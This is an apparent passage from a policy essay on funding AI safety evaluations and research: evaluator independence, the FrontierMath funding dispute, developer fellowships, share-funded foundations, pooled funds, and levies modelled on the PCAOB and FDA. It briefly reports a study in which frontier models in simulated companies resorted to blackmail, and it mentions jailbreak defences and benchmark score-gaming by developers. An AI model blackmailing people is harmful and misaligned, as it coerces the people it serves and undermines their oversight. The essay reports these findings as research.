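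The evaluator also has more to lose. *Embedded Assessments* suggests that developers could protect their secrets with company-managed laptops, limits on taking notes away and waiting periods before evaluators can work for a competitor. These precautions are reasonable, but they mean that a team that loses the client after a year inside the company could leave with little more than general experience.

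The paper acknowledges that working closely with a developer can threaten an evaluator's independence. It suggests rotating evaluators where there are enough of them, or having colleagues who are not embedded review the findings. The second option is cheaper and keeps the team's knowledge, but those colleagues would have to rely largely on evidence chosen by the embedded team.

Other industries have used permanent inspectors for years. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two at each plant, and a federal bank regulator keeps staff at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Those inspectors may also grow too friendly with the people they inspect, but a power plant can't dismiss them the way an AI developer can usually dismiss an evaluator it invited.

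### Who owned FrontierMath?

Ownership of a test can also tie an evaluator to a developer, as happened with FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had paid for it. On 20 December, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored about 25% on FrontierMath in OpenAI's own tests. Epoch AI updated its paper the same day to thank OpenAI for its support, but did not say what OpenAI had received in return.

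Epoch AI explained its arrangement with OpenAI in January 2025, after public criticism. According to its *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see the problems and solutions, except for a set that Epoch AI was still finalising. Epoch AI could test any company's model on the problems and publish the results. It needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else, and had also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement.

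In a comment on the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the funder and its access to the data until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. OpenAI's agreement not to train models on the problems was only verbal.

Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems knew that an AI company was paying but not which one, and others didn't even know that. Epoch AI later said the contract had allowed it to tell them that the sponsor was an AI company, so it can't blame OpenAI for that part of the secrecy.

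None of this shows that OpenAI cheated. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed the o3 score was legitimate but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it without an independent test. A company can also benefit from a test without training on it. As commenters on the post pointed out, it can run the test on many experimental models and keep the changes that raise the score.

Epoch AI's remedy was to withhold the solutions to a set of 50 problems from OpenAI, which would still own the problems and see the questions. The economist Paul Romer criticised this compromise in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, arguing for a test on problems that no one at OpenAI had seen in advance. The criticism seems fair, because a company that has the questions can try to work out the answers.

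Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. It also changed the ownership terms for its newer work. According to its *About FrontierMath*, Epoch AI alone owns Open Problems, a collection of unsolved mathematics problems launched in July 2026. Any company can buy access to the programs that check solutions, but OpenAI was the only buyer at launch.

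OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the original benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. In June 2026, Epoch AI released an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Some of these errors may have lasted longer because the problems were secret and few outsiders could check them. Epoch AI also lists a FrontierMath data audit among its 2026 projects for OpenAI, so the two were still working together on the benchmark more than a year after the dispute. But the relationship wasn't exclusive, since Epoch AI also evaluated a Google DeepMind system on FrontierMath that year.

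### Ways to loosen the tie

Evaluators should generally own their tests, while developers own the software that connects those tests to their internal systems. An evaluator that owns a test can use it with several developers and withhold the answers from all of them, but it also has to find the money to build the test. A LessWrong commenter estimated from Epoch AI's job advertisements that FrontierMath cost between $400,000 and $2 million. A small evaluator might need a grant to cover that, or have to charge every client a share.

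Open-source software reduces what an evaluator has to spend on each developer. In 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute released Inspect, free software for writing and running AI evaluations. METR moved its measurements to Inspect in January 2026. If using Inspect cut the cost of the developer-specific part of the illustrative tools from $1.5 million to $0.6 million, the evaluator would have $0.9 million less at risk, and a replacement evaluator would need that much less to take over.

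The software is free, but evaluators still have to convert old tests and connect them to each developer's systems. A shared tool may also fit those systems less well. Williamson notes that suppliers can often redesign a product so that it is less specific to one buyer, though it then performs somewhat worse.

A developer can protect itself by keeping a second evaluator ready to take over. In the illustrative case, this would cost $2.2 million ($1.5 million for a second set of tools and $0.7 million in staff time) before the second evaluator had audited anything. Giving the second evaluator a small part of each audit would be cheaper. But having a replacement ready also gives the developer more power to pressure its evaluator, and could make it easier to shop around for a lenient report.

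Handover duties make a change of evaluator less disruptive. The outgoing evaluator might have to explain its methods, provide its test records and work alongside its successor for a month. Four people from each organisation working full time for four weeks would cost about $192,000 at $150 an hour. The outgoing team has little reason to help a competitor, so the contract should pay it separately for this work. The successor should also design some tests of its own, or it may miss the same problems the old team missed.

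Multi-year terms can stop the developer from cutting the fee as soon as the evaluator has built its tools, but both sides lose flexibility. The developer may be stuck with a disappointing team, and harder tests may push the evaluator's costs above the agreed fee. A formula for adjusting the fee would help, though disputes over it could create another opportunity for hold-up.

Termination payments address the $1.5 million problem most directly. The developer would promise to pay whatever part of the tools' cost the evaluator had not yet recovered: $1.5 million if it ended the contract before the first audit, $1.0 million after the first and $0.5 million after the second. The evaluator could then refuse the offer of $3.6 million, because R would again be $1.5 million and the evaluator's lowest acceptable fee would return to $4.0 million. The payments would also make it more expensive to dismiss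 an auditor after an unwelcome finding, although $1.5 million wouldn't deter a large developer for long.

These payments cost the developer nothing if the relationship lasts for all three audits. But they give the evaluator less reason to economise on tools, so the contract should cap the amount. The developer will also want an exception for careless work. It could abuse that exception by calling an honest evaluator careless, so a referee chosen in advance should decide whether it applies.

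## Developer money for open-ended safety research

Fixed terms and termination payments suit work that both sides can describe in advance. They usually can't describe open-ended safety research that way because nobody knows whether the method they want exists, so a developer can only pay people to look for it.

### Why a developer can't order a discovery

A failed project can be worth what it cost, provided the team made a serious attempt. Suppose a research idea has a 50% chance of being sound, and a good team would make a sound idea work 60% of the time. If the team fails, the chance that the idea is sound falls to

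(0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) = 29%

and other researchers have a good reason to try something else. A team that hardly tried might have had only a 10% chance of making a sound idea work, so its failure would lower the figure only to 47%. The funder may see the same disappointing report in both cases. Paying only for success wouldn't help, because researchers would then have no financial reason to write up their failures.

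Published research also helps the funder's rivals, just as shared testing tools do. Suppose a project costs $1 million and has a 10% chance of finding a safety method worth $4 million to each of six developers. Its expected value is $2.4 million to the six together but only $0.4 million to any one of them. On these figures, no developer would pay for it alone, though all six would gain by sharing the cost. The economists Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow made this argument about basic research around 1960. A developer could keep the method secret, but then the method would not make other companies' models safer.

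### What each form of payment rewards

Funders have several ways to pay for work with an unknown result, and each attracts a different kind of research.

| Form of payment | What it tends to reward | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted grant | A good record and the funder's trust | Unknown teams rarely get one |
| Project grant | A convincing plan | Researchers may propose what they already expect to work |
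| Fellowship | Promising people, and projects they can finish in months | Little time for slow or risky ideas |
| Computing credits | Experiments on the donor's models | Credits don't pay salaries, and theorists hardly need them |
| Milestone payments | Reaching the next agreed stage | A team may continue with a plan it no longer believes in |
| Prize | A result that judges can recognise | Teams bear the cost of their own failures |
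| Advance purchase commitment | A product that meets a specification | Somebody must be able to write the specification |

Evidence from biology favours long, flexible funding. In 2011, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared scientists appointed by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which funds people for years and tolerates early failure, with similarly accomplished scientists on ordinary US government project grants. The Howard Hughes scientists published about 39% more papers and nearly twice as many in the top 1% by citations. They also had more flops, as one would expect from people who took more risks. The institute didn't choose its scientists at random, and it gave them more money, so the terms of the grants may not explain the whole difference.

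Prizes shift the risk of failure from the funder to the researchers. A team that spends $1 million for a 10% chance of success needs a prize of $10 million to break even on average, and it has to find the $1 million first. The Inverse Scaling Prize, launched in 2022, offered up to $250,000 for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Its organisers awarded 11 third prizes but no first or second prizes. The funder spent little, but a small nonprofit couldn't rely on such a contest to pay salaries.

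In an advance purchase commitment, a buyer promises to pay for a product that doesn't exist yet. Five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion this way to pneumococcal vaccines, and suppliers began making them for poor countries. The donors could specify what the vaccine had to do. Developers might use the same method for secure testing equipment, but they couldn't write a useful specification for a new theory of how models form goals.

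### What developers pay for now

Anthropic runs a four-month fellowship that more than 200 people have joined since early 2025. Mentors at Anthropic propose projects that fit the company's research priorities, and fellows choose from these and help shape them. For its 2026 cohorts, Anthropic offered a stipend of $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for computing. Over 17 weeks, this comes to roughly $125,000 per fellow, excluding the mentors' time. At that rate, 200 fellows would cost about $25 million.

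Fellows are supposed to produce something public, and more than 65% have published work from the programme. Some of that work is unflattering to Anthropic. One project tested 16 frontier models in simulated companies and found that models from several developers, including Anthropic, would resort to harmful behaviour such as blackmail. Another developed a method for blocking new jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) from only a few examples, which Anthropic used in its own safeguards. In its description of the programme, Anthropic doesn't say who owns the code and data that fellows produce, or who decides whether a fellow can publish something the company objects to.

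The fellowship also recruits staff for Anthropic. More than 35% of past fellows, or at least 70 people if that share applies to all 200, went on to work there full-time. This may be good for Anthropic's safety work, but it leaves fewer people to examine the company from outside. Not every place is for safety research. USC Viterbi (2026), an engineering school, lists tracks for January 2027 that include reinforcement learning and the performance of machine-learning systems.

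OpenAI's first Safety Fellowship runs from September 2026 to February 2027. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026), fellows receive a monthly stipend, computing support and mentoring from OpenAI staff, but no access to OpenAI's internal systems. Each fellow must produce a substantial output, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. This requirement is reasonable for a five-month programme, though it favours projects that are fairly sure to produce something.

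OpenAI has also funded university research directly. In 2024, its nonprofit gave the University of California, Berkeley, $950,000 for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). The company made its clearest promise about publication in a field other than alignment, when it pledged $2 million to a research network on AI and children in November 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026) reports that the teams will control their conclusions and publish negative or inconclusive findings.

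OpenAI gave up more control when it contributed $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) to the Alignment Project, a research fund set up by the UK's AI Security Institute. Its contribution makes up about 21% of the £27 million fund, to which Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also contributed. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI says that its money does not influence how the fund selects projects. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, staff shortlisted 101 of more than 800 applications, and expert reviewers and a moderation board then chose 60.

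The projects range from economics to the mathematics of training, and many of them probably wouldn't fit a company's short-term plans. But the fund's future isn't secure. The institute first promised a second round for summer 2026, but later wrote on its page *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme is unlikely this year. A researcher who needs five years of support can't rely on a single round of grants.

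Google DeepMind's funding for outside safety research is harder to trace. Neither Google DeepMind nor Google is on the Alignment Project's list of backers. MATS, a programme that trains new AI safety researchers, does list Google as a donor in its *Financial Transparency*. Google gave it Gemini credits worth an estimated $100,000 in 2025. OpenAI gave it product access worth about $120,000 in 2026, and Anthropic gave it about $35,000 of credits in 2024.

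These gifts are small beside the roughly $20.9 million in cash donations that MATS received in 2025. About 96% of that money came from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures, a foundation which funds much of Coefficient Giving's grantmaking. Losing Google's credits would hardly threaten MATS, but the credits may still influence what its trainees study, because someone with free use of Gemini will probably run experiments on Gemini.

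### Money that comes from developers' shares

These programmes are tiny compared with the charitable wealth that developers' shares have created. At the end of 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation had about $167 billion, almost all of it in OpenAI equity or rights to shares. This made it the largest US charity by estimated assets, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

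The foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, or 0.02% of that sum. Community groups received $40.5 million of it, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. In December 2026, the Chinese news site TMTPost reported that the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars.

Only part of this money is for safety research. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, said the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, a programme he leads. The programme covers the safety of AI models, biological threats, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. Zaremba did not say how much each area would receive.

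Anthropic's shares could produce even more. The company listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share.

| Source | Commitment | Estimated value | Amount set aside for safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion over time for health and AI resilience | Assets of $167 billion at the end of 2025 | Not stated |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of the company's shares | $71 billion at $83 a share | Not stated |
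| Anthropic's founders | 80% of their shares | $112 billion at $83 a share | Not stated |
| Anthropic's staff, with the company's matching gifts | Shares pledged to charities they choose | About $76 billion | Up to the donors |

The staff figure comes from TechCrunch estimates reported in UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of the money from Anthropic's shares will go to AI safety research and to groups linked with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to give. But donors haven't given most of it yet. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* notes that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until next spring. The founders can also withdraw their pledges, according to Dagens PS, a Swedish business site.

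The two companies' charitable arms give outsiders different amounts of control. Anthropic's fund will be a wholly owned company, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'*, so Anthropic will ultimately decide what it supports. The OpenAI Foundation is a separate nonprofit, but its chair, Bret Taylor, has also chaired OpenAI's board since 2023. In September 2026, Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher who once worked at OpenAI, joined the foundation's board. He may well improve its choice of research, but his appointment doesn't remove the foundation's interest in OpenAI's success.

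For example, suppose a foundation holds $100 billion of one developer's shares and gives $10 million to researchers, who then find a serious flaw in that developer's model. If publication lowers the share price by 0.1%, the foundation loses $100 million, ten times the grant. Its trustees may not think this way, and a shareholder can gain in the long run if researchers find a flaw before it causes an accident. But a foundation with no shares in the company would have no such loss to consider.

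The foundation's budget also rises and falls with the company's share price. If it gives away 1% of its assets each year and the shares halve in value, its annual giving falls from $1 billion to $500 million. Anthropic's fund holds nearly 850 million shares, so a move between $83 and $95 a share, both recent prices, changes its value by about $10 billion, more than 250 times the size of the whole Alignment Project. The advantage of tying safety money to AI shares is that the money grows when AI is succeeding and the research probably matters more. The danger is that a serious AI accident could cut the budget just when researchers have the most to investigate.

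Selling some shares early and keeping enough cash for several years of grants would reduce both problems. Paying multi-year grants in advance would also help, since a researcher who already has the money doesn't need to watch the share price.

Older safety donors have links to Anthropic too. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supports Coefficient Giving, was an early investor in the company. A spokesperson told The New York Times that Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit last year so that they wouldn't profit personally. The move addresses private gain, but how much money the stake provides for charity still depends on Anthropic's value.

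*Who Funds the Watchdogs* (2026), an essay on safety funding, reports that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded what is now Coefficient Giving, joined Anthropic in 2025 and is married to its president. The essay found no evidence that Karnofsky's role had influenced any grant. It also describes SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates developers' safety practices and gets much of its money from Jaan Tallinn, an early Anthropic investor. SaferAI ranks Anthropic first but has lowered the company's score several times, so Tallinn's funding hasn't stopped it from criticising Anthropic.

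The essay also gives Redwood Research as an example of the risk of relying on a few donors. Redwood's annual revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. These figures may overstate the loss of funding, because nonprofits often record all of a multi-year grant as revenue in the grant's first year. Redwood kept working by drawing on its savings.

### What sponsorship does to conclusions

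The best evidence on sponsored research comes from medicine. In a 2017 review for Cochrane, a nonprofit that combines the results of medical studies, Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues examined 75 papers that compared drug and device studies with and without industry sponsorship. Sponsored studies reported favourable results on whether a treatment worked 1.27 times as often as the others (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37). At that ratio, if half of the unsponsored studies had favourable results, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies also reached favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51).

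Poor methods don't seem to explain the difference, since sponsored studies did about as well as others on most standard quality checks and better at blinding (keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment). Sponsors may have compared their drugs with weak alternatives, chosen favourable outcomes to measure, or left disappointing studies unpublished. Companies may also choose to sponsor the drugs most likely to work. Sponsored studies' conclusions agreed with their own results only 0.83 times as often as other studies' conclusions did. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low.

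An AI researcher could produce a similar bias without reporting any false numbers, for example by testing a new safeguard only against old or simple attacks, which will make it look strong. The incentive to favor the funder is probably weaker than in medicine when the research is theoretical, because a new theorem about training doesn't help sell a particular model. It is stronger when a developer pays for a study of whether its own safeguards work.

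There is much less direct evidence from AI. In a 2021 paper, Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla found that among AI researchers at four leading universities whose funding they could trace, about half had received money from large technology companies. This finding does not show whether the money changed the researchers' results. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* found that company-funded papers mostly cite other company-funded papers, which could narrow the field even if every paper is accurate.

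### What it does to the questions

A body of research can be biased even if every study in it is correct, because funders pay for some questions and not others. Developers have good reason to fund work on better monitoring, which they can use, but much less reason to fund research on whether they should delay their next model or whether companies keep their voluntary safety promises.

In medicine too, Fabbri, Lai and colleagues reviewed 36 studies in 2018 and found that industry tends to steer research towards products and activities that companies can sell. In AI, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared safety and reliability papers from five leading companies and six universities. The companies' research increasingly focused on aligning and testing models before release, and less on problems during use, such as bias. The study doesn't show what companies pay outsiders to research,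 but a company seems unlikely to fund work on questions that its own staff neglect.

The right to publish protects researchers' conclusions but does little to get neglected questions studied. A fellow at Anthropic may be free to publish whatever an experiment finds, but the experiment usually starts from a mentor's idea. OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project gives researchers more freedom, since they propose the projects and outside reviewers choose among them. But a developer can still choose which fund to support, and it may prefer one that pays for technical research over one that pays for research on how to regulate AI companies.

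### The case for developer money

Developers can offer outside researchers practical knowledge and a chance to see their work deployed, which most donors can't. They know where their safeguards fail in practice, and their engineers can often quickly tell a newcomer that an idea has already failed. The jailbreak project began as a fellow's experiment and became a working part of Anthropic's defences, which would have been much harder without people inside the company who needed it.

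Developers can also act quickly. A company can approve a four-month project and have results before a public funder has finished reviewing applications. A model may be out of date within a year, so a slow grant can pay for the study of a system nobody uses any more. Developers can afford to fund far more research than they do now. The Alignment Project turned down more than 700 applications, and even if only a tenth deserved support, funding those would cost about £32 million at the average grant of £450,000.

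As with audits, access is potentially the strongest argument for developer funding, since some experiments need a model's internal calculations or unreleased versions. OpenAI makes this point about its own research, though it also accepts that companies have no advantage in many other kinds of useful inquiry. But its fellows can't use its internal systems, and Anthropic's fellows work mainly with open models and public interfaces. Outsiders could do much of that work with funding from any source. A developer could offer something a foundation couldn't if it gave researchers deeper access and let an independent panel pick the projects.

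## Pooled funds, levies and payers other than the examined company

In a pooled fund, several developers contribute money and a separate body decides how to spend it. A levy works in much the same way, except that the law makes developers pay and sets each one's charge by a formula. Under either model, an independent panel can choose auditors as well as research projects, so that developers don't choose their own auditors. However, a developer still has several chances to regain influence after it has paid.

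### From payment to report

A pool has to assess and collect contributions, set priorities, assign and pay evaluators, and check their work. The table suggests who should make each decision.

| Step | Who should decide | How developers could regain influence |
|---|---|---|
| Assess contributions | The fund's board or a legislature, using a published formula | Lobby for a measure that suits them, or report low figures |
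| Collect the money | The fund, or a government agency | Pay late, or threaten to leave |
| Set priorities | A board on which developers have few votes or none | Supply most of the technical advice |
| Assign an evaluator | The fund's staff, by lot among qualified evaluators | Reject evaluators on security grounds |
| Pay the evaluator | The fund, on fixed dates | Offer free credits, consulting work or jobs |
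| Check the work | A body that did not choose the evaluator | Withhold test logs or old model versions |

Developers could influence which evaluator they are assigned, without attracting much attention, by rejecting others as security risks. If the fund draws at random from three qualified evaluators, a developer's favourite has a one-in-three chance. Rejecting one of the others raises the chance to one in two, and rejecting both guarantees the favourite. The fund should therefore have all six developers vet every evaluator before any draw, and let an outside referee rule on later objections. A draw also needs several capable evaluators, which the field may not have for specialised work such as biological testing.

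A fund that relies on voluntary annual payments has much the same weakness as an evaluator that relies on one client. The fund's staff may hesitate to assign a tough evaluator to a large contributor just before that company decides whether to renew. Three-year commitments paid in advance would help, as would a long notice period for leaving.

Pooling also doesn't guarantee evaluators adequate access. A developer could pay its full share and then give the assigned evaluator only four days for testing. The agreement that creates the pool should therefore commit every member to minimum testing times and access. The Gujarat trial combined central payment with random assignment and repeat checks, so its results don't show that pooled payment alone would be enough.

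### Why each developer waits for the others

Suppose $1 of shared work, such as building a set of tests, yields $3 of benefit split equally among six developers, or $0.50 each. A developer that paid the whole dollar would lose $0.50, so none pays alone, although the six together would gain $2. Each would rather benefit while another pays, which economists call free-riding. In general, if $1 of work yields m dollars of benefit split equally among n firms, a firm gains by paying alone only when m is greater than n.

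Some developers could still gain by forming a pool without the rest. If k of them share the dollar equally, each pays $1 ÷ k and receives $0.50 in benefits, so members of a group of three or more receive more than they pay. But a large voluntary group is unstable. In a group of four, each member pays $0.25 and has a net gain of $0.25. A member that leaves gains $0.50 if the other three continue, and they have reason to, since each would still have a net gain of about $0.17. If one of those three then leaves, the remaining two only break even and might stop. This example suggests that voluntary pools will tend to be smaller than they should be, with several companies benefiting without paying.

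Developers could instead promise to pay only if all six do. Each would then have a reason to join, because it would gain about $0.33 by joining and nothing by refusing. But any one of them, including a developer that doesn't want better tests, could block the work by refusing, which it couldn't do under a levy.

Free-riding is a bigger problem for evaluation infrastructure and research than for audits, because an audited developer gets some of the audit's benefit. This gives the developer a reason to buy an audit, but not necessarily a demanding one.

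### Dividing $24 million

The six illustrative audits cost $24 million a year in total. Fortune reported in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November. Auditing all six developers would cost about 0.05% of that. The industry can afford the audits, so the harder problem is how to divide the cost.

The next table uses invented revenues and numbers of models for six developers. The contributions are in millions of dollars.

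| Developer | Revenue | Models a year | Equal shares | By revenue | By models | Half equal, half by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50 billion | 4 | 4.0 | 10.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| B | $40 billion | 6 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| C | $15 billion | 8 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 3.5 |
| D | $10 billion | 2 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| E | $4 billion | 3 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| F | $1 billion | 1 | 4.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.1 |

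Equal shares favour the largest companies. Developer F would pay 0.4% of its revenue and Developer A only 0.008%. But each developer would contribute only 16.7% of the pool, so no single departure would ruin it.

Splitting the cost in proportion to revenue favours small companies, but it makes the pool depend on A for 42% of its money. It also favours a well-funded developer that has built a dangerous model but sells very little. The definition of revenue matters a great deal for Google and Meta, which earn most of their money from advertising. If the formula counts the whole group's revenue, they pay more because of businesses that may have little to do with frontier models. If it counts only AI revenue, accountants have to decide how much of an advertising sale came from AI.

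A charge per model favours developers that release few models, and it probably matches the auditors' workload most closely. But a developer could avoid it by calling a new model an update, and the charge might discourage it from replacing a flawed model with a safer one. A mixed formula is a reasonable compromise for a voluntary pool because it limits both the largest contributor's influence and the smallest contributor's burden. It is less necessary under a levy, because the largest contributor can't leave.

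### The developers' existing fund

Developers already have a small pooled fund for research. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page, the fund dates from October 2023 and has received more than $10 million from the Forum's founders (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) and four philanthropic donors. That total might pay for two and a half of the illustrative audits.

The fund has also lost its independent administrator. The Meridian Institute, a separate nonprofit, originally managed it but announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Forum has run the fund directly since then. The organisation that spends the money now answers to some of the companies that supplied it, though this doesn't prove that it chooses grants less well. A future pool should name a replacement administrator in its founding documents.

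In December 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* listed 11 recipients, chosen from more than 100 proposals. They shared over $5 million, an average of roughly $450,000 each. The announcement came about a year after the calls for proposals, so pooling money didn't make the process fast. The Forum intends to spend the fund's remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent obstacles.

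Several recipients, including Apollo Research and SecureBio, also evaluate developers' models. Apollo refuses separate grants from companies whose models it tests. A pooled grant might not break that rule, because no single company awards it, but much of the money still comes from those companies. Whether pooling protects an evaluator's independence depends on who controls the pool.

Koivula and Tlaie propose a larger AI Assessment Fund, perhaps an expansion of the existing one. Companies might contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. When the proposal appeared in July 2025, the top companies were each spending $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would pay about $10 million to $50 million. Six companies would together contribute at least $57 million, more than twice the cost of the illustrative audits. The money left over could pay for shared tests or for investigations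 of suspicious findings.

Capital spending is easy to find in a public company's accounts, and contributions based on it would grow as developers built more data centres. However, a developer that rents its computing power may have little capital spending, because the cloud company owns the equipment. The formula would need to count rented computing too.

Under the proposal, an independent nonprofit would select and pay the assessors, with advice from industry and civil society. It would rotate assessors and give them a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions. This is a much stronger design than simply pooling companies' money, though it would be hard to sanction a company that could leave the fund at any time.

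Koivula and Tlaie take inspiration from Germany, where a boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865 led more than 20 business owners to set up an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into TÜV, which now inspects cars and many other products. Boiler owners had a strong reason to join, because an explosion could destroy their factories. An AI accident may do most of its damage to people who have no connection with the developer, so developers may be slower to follow the boiler owners' example.

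### What competition law allows

A voluntary pool must also comply with competition law because its members are rivals. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal in themselves and judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

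A court would probably judge a fund that pays for shared safety tests under the rule of reason. An agreement among the six developers to cap what any of them will pay for an audit would be riskier, because they make up most of the market and could force evaluators' prices down. Exchanging sales forecasts or release dates to calculate contributions could also create legal risk. The hardest case is an agreement to hold back any model that fails an audit, because a court might see it as a plan to restrict output.

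The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection from antitrust liability. It applies the rule of reason to qualifying projects and limits damages to the actual loss, instead of the usual three times that amount. But it excludes agreements that restrict output. Federal guidelines also described "safety zones" for low-risk collaborations between competitors, but the government withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. Companies can still ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan.

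Uncertainty may deter developers even from legal projects. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they tested only those already public, and Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may have been one reason. An outside administrator could reduce the risk by keeping each company's figures confidential and negotiating separately with each evaluator. Developers should also stay free to buy extra audits and make their own release decisions. A levy avoids most of these problems because the companies would be obeying a law, not making an agreement with each other.

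### A levy to check the auditors

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of US public companies, has a compulsory levy called the accounting support fee. SEC (2011), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission, describes the original formula. If B is the board's budget, R is the fees it collects from accounting firms and Mᵢ is company i's average stock market value, then company i pays

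(B − R) × Mᵢ ÷ (total market value of all the companies)

Large companies therefore pay most of the total. In the board's first bills, the largest 1,000 companies owed 87% of the total and nearly two-thirds of companies owed $1,000 or less, according to Euromoney's *Large US corporates take Sarbanes-Oxley hit*. Ordinary companies worth $75 million or less now generally pay nothing, according to the PCAOB's *Accounting Support Fee* page. A later law made securities brokers and dealers contribute too.

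Because thousands of payers are legally required to fund the board, no company can punish it by withholding money. But the SEC approves the board's budget every year, and a government that wants weaker oversight can cut it. For 2026, the SEC approved a budget of $362.1 million, 9.4% less than the year before, and reduced the levy by 18.4% to $306.0 million. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said the levy "functions as a tax" (quoted in SEC 2026).

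It is too early to tell how much harm the cut will do. George Botic, then the board's acting chair, said the board could still do its job and that spending in 2025 was already about 6% below budget, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget, board member salaries in historic move*. Another member wanted deeper cuts. The National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) reports that the SEC has been hiring its own team to investigate auditors, which may mean it is taking over the board's main enforcement role.

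The levy pays for inspections, while each company still hires and pays its own auditor. A similar levy for AI would cost little. If re-examining an audit cost half as much as the audit itself, two re-examinations a year would cost $4 million, or about $667,000 each if split equally among six developers. But six developers would be a much less reliable source of funding than thousands of companies, because they could lobby together against the overseer's budget and each would pay a large enough share to notice.

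### Fees for reviewing drugs

Drug companies pay the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review their products, but they can't choose the reviewers or go to a more lenient agency for approval to sell in the United States. From October 2026, an application that includes clinical data costs $4,600,753, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. That happens to be near the $4 million cost of the illustrative audit. The agency expects about $1.5 billion in base revenue from prescription drug fees this financial year.

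Congress introduced these fees in 1992 to speed up reviews, and they came with deadlines for the agency. The average approval time fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 months in 2002. In *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues attribute about two-thirds of the fall to the fee laws, with most of the effect in the first five years.

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that the earlier access to drugs from faster reviews gave patients a benefit equivalent to 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons caused a loss of at most about 56,000 years, less than a third of the lowest estimate of the benefit.

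The deadlines appear to have made some decisions worse. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that approvals piled up just before the deadlines, which were six months for priority drugs and ten for most others. Drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later, including withdrawals and severe warnings. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggests that officials had too little time for late discussions of risks. The size of the effect remains uncertain because an earlier study by Carpenter and two other researchers led to a dispute with FDA officials, and neither study randomly assigned drugs to deadlines.

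Both findings can be true, because a policy may save lives overall and still cause avoidable mistakes. The money itself may have improved the reviews. The scoping review *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* cites research in which extra staff paid for by the fees improved the agency's performance. It also cites a study in which differences between companies had less effect on review times after the fees began. An AI levy could pay for staff without a commitment to finish each audit before a release date.

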